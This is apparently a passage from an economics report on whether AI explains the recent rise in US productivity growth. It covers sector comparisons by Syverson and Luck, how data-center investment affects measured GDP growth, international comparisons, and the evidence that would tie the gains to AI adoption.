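Syverson also compared sectors, but the result was more ambiguous. He calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. He then compared the change in that contribution from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the share of the sector's companies that reported adopting AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, giving larger employers more weight.

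Sectors with more AI adoption tended to show a larger increase, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. This was largely because retail had one of the biggest increases even though relatively few retailers used AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson calls this "thin statistical ice", since removing the case that fits a relationship worst makes it stronger.

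BLS recorded rising TFP in 13 of 21 major industries in 2024, led by retail and agriculture, so retail's improvement doesn't just reflect his method. A complete explanation of the pickup therefore has to account for gains in industries that use little AI.

Syverson and Luck don't contradict each other as much as it seems:

| | Syverson | Luck |
|---|---|---|
| What is compared across industries | Change in contribution to national productivity growth | Slowdown in hours and change in productivity growth |
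| Period | 2019–2025 against 2007–2019 | From 2022, with productivity only through 2024 |
| Measure of AI | Share of companies using it in 2025 | Six exposure measures, including one of actual Claude use |
| Result | Positive but possibly chance; stronger without retail | No relationship |

Syverson's data include 2025, when AI use was much more common, but also 2020–2022, when generative AI can't have mattered much. If finance and professional services became more productive by moving to remote work in 2020, for example, his chart would show higher productivity growth in sectors that adopted AI only later. Companies that adopt new technology early may also be better run. Either problem could create a positive correlation between AI adoption and productivity growth even if AI had no effect.

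### How AI investment raises GDP before anyone benefits from AI

Spending on data centers can increase GDP even if the AI inside them never makes a business more efficient. GDP counts a new building as output when it is built, even if nobody uses it. Syverson notes that by 2025 AI investment had become large enough to be clearly visible in the national figures.

Imports offset part of the effect of data center spending on GDP. If an American company spends $100 million on a data center, including $60 million on servers made abroad, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million. GDP includes only what the country produces, so it rises by $40 million.

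What matters for growth is the change in spending from one year to the next. Suppose 60 percent of AI investment always goes to imported equipment and GDP is $30 trillion:

| Year | AI investment | Change in investment | Change in imports | Direct effect on GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 billion | – | – | – |
| 2 | $600 billion | +$200 billion | +$120 billion | +0.3 points |
| 3 | $600 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
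| 4 | $400 billion | −$200 billion | −$120 billion | −0.3 points |

In year 3 the country is still building at a record pace, but the building adds nothing to growth. In year 4 building is still enormous but smaller than the year before, and the decline reduces growth. An investment boom can therefore look like a rise in the trend while it speeds up and like a slump when it slows down.

The direct effect on productivity is smaller, because building data centers adds hours of work as well as output. Labor productivity rises only if that work produces more per hour than the average job. Strong demand can also raise measured productivity indirectly, by leading suppliers to use their existing staff and machines more intensively until demand weakens. The near-zero growth in utilization-adjusted TFP would fit this explanation.

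Completed data centers also add to the country's capital, which raises labor productivity through capital deepening. Through 2025, this effect was hard to see in total capital input. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it grew 2.7 percent in 2025, in line with the previous four years. In 2024, the latest year with a breakdown by type of capital, information processing equipment contributed only 0.3 points to capital input growth, less than in 2019. Software and research contributed much more, but they already did before generative AI. Capital per hour has risen faster than it did before the pandemic partly because hours worked have grown slowly.

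The San Francisco Fed sees a parallel with the 1990s, when labor productivity began to grow faster than TFP around mid-1996. Heavy investment preceded wider productivity gains then, and it may do so again, but investment shows only that companies expect AI to pay off.

### Britain, the euro area and Canada

Companies in Britain, the euro area and Canada can buy access to most of the same AI models as American companies. If using those models had raised American productivity growth by most of a percentage point, there should be some sign of it in those economies too. But output per hour in all three grew much more slowly than in the United States in the first half of the 2020s. This suggests that much of the American pickup came from conditions specific to the United States, such as strong demand or workers moving to new jobs.

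The comparison is limited because American firms may have adopted AI sooner or reorganized their work more thoroughly than firms elsewhere. Most of the leading AI companies are also in the United States, so their sales and much of their research count toward American GDP even when the customers are abroad. A boom in producing AI would therefore show up mainly in American statistics, unlike a boom in using it, which should spread to other countries.

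British data are a weak check for now because low response rates in the Office for National Statistics' household survey have made estimates of hours worked unreliable. The office published its productivity estimates for the third quarter of 2026 on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *UK Publishes Third-Quarter Labor Productivity Estimates for 2026* (2026). These estimates combine early GDP figures with labor-market statistics. Comparing the same industries across countries would be more informative than comparing national totals. If productivity growth sped up at banks and software firms that adopted AI, and did so in Toronto and Frankfurt as well as New York, American demand or labor laws could not easily explain it.

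### Which thresholds the United States has crossed

| Threshold | Evidence so far | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 points above the 1.5% baseline, the change that revisions alone could create over five years | 0.7 points above since the end of 2019 | Yes, narrowly |
| Average above 1.8% for the 2020s, as in Brynjolfsson's bet | 2.2% so far | On course |
| 2.5–3% for ten years, an ordinary technology boom | 2.2–2.4% for about four years | No |
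| 4% for five years, too fast for an ordinary boom | No year-on-year rate above 3.3% since the start of 2024 | No |
| 20–30% a year, explosive growth | Highest recent quarter 5.2%, annualized | No |

Errors in official statistics are unlikely to change these results much. Adding the full percentage point that the statistics might be missing would bring growth since 2022 to between 3.2 and 3.4 percent. That would be a strong ordinary boom, still below the 3.5 percent cutoff.

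The figures so far are what one would expect if AI were a normal technology in the early stages of adoption, but also if it had done almost nothing yet, or if a much faster acceleration were still several years away. They are strong evidence only against forecasts that AI would have transformed the economy by 2026.

### What would connect faster growth to AI

Timing would be one of the best clues. If AI is responsible, productivity should grow faster in a company or industry after it adopts AI, with a larger increase where adoption goes further. Data from individual companies could show this much better than sector averages. Syverson says a few case studies have shown convincing gains in particular workplaces. Companies that introduced AI in randomly chosen offices first would provide stronger evidence, since the offices would otherwise be similar.

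AI use would also have to be spreading fast enough to explain the size of the gains. Annual TFP growth has risen by about 0.4 points since 2019. Under the simple formula used to forecast AI's effects, producing that increase would require firms to start using AI in another 1.8 percent of all work each year with the savings per task that Aghion and Bunel expect, or another 2.6 percent with Acemoglu's smaller savings. From 2023 to 2025, that would add up to between 5 and 8 percent of all work. That isn't impossible, but it would require regular use in production, with measurable savings. A company that tells a survey it uses AI may have only a few employees who occasionally ask a chatbot for help.

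Faster TFP growth should also appear among the users of AI, such as banks, law firms and hospitals. If it appeared only among companies that make chips or run data centers, the boom would be in producing AI rather than using it. The gains should last after AI investment levels off, and the result shouldn't depend on leaving out a sector that doesn't fit the pattern, such as retail.

Economists can already begin one of these checks, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* now covers 2025, a year later than the industry data Luck used. If industries more exposed to AI still showed no larger productivity gains in 2025, the case for an AI effect would be weaker. Larger gains would be more persuasive evidence of an effect if the same industries had shown no unusual gains before they adopted AI.
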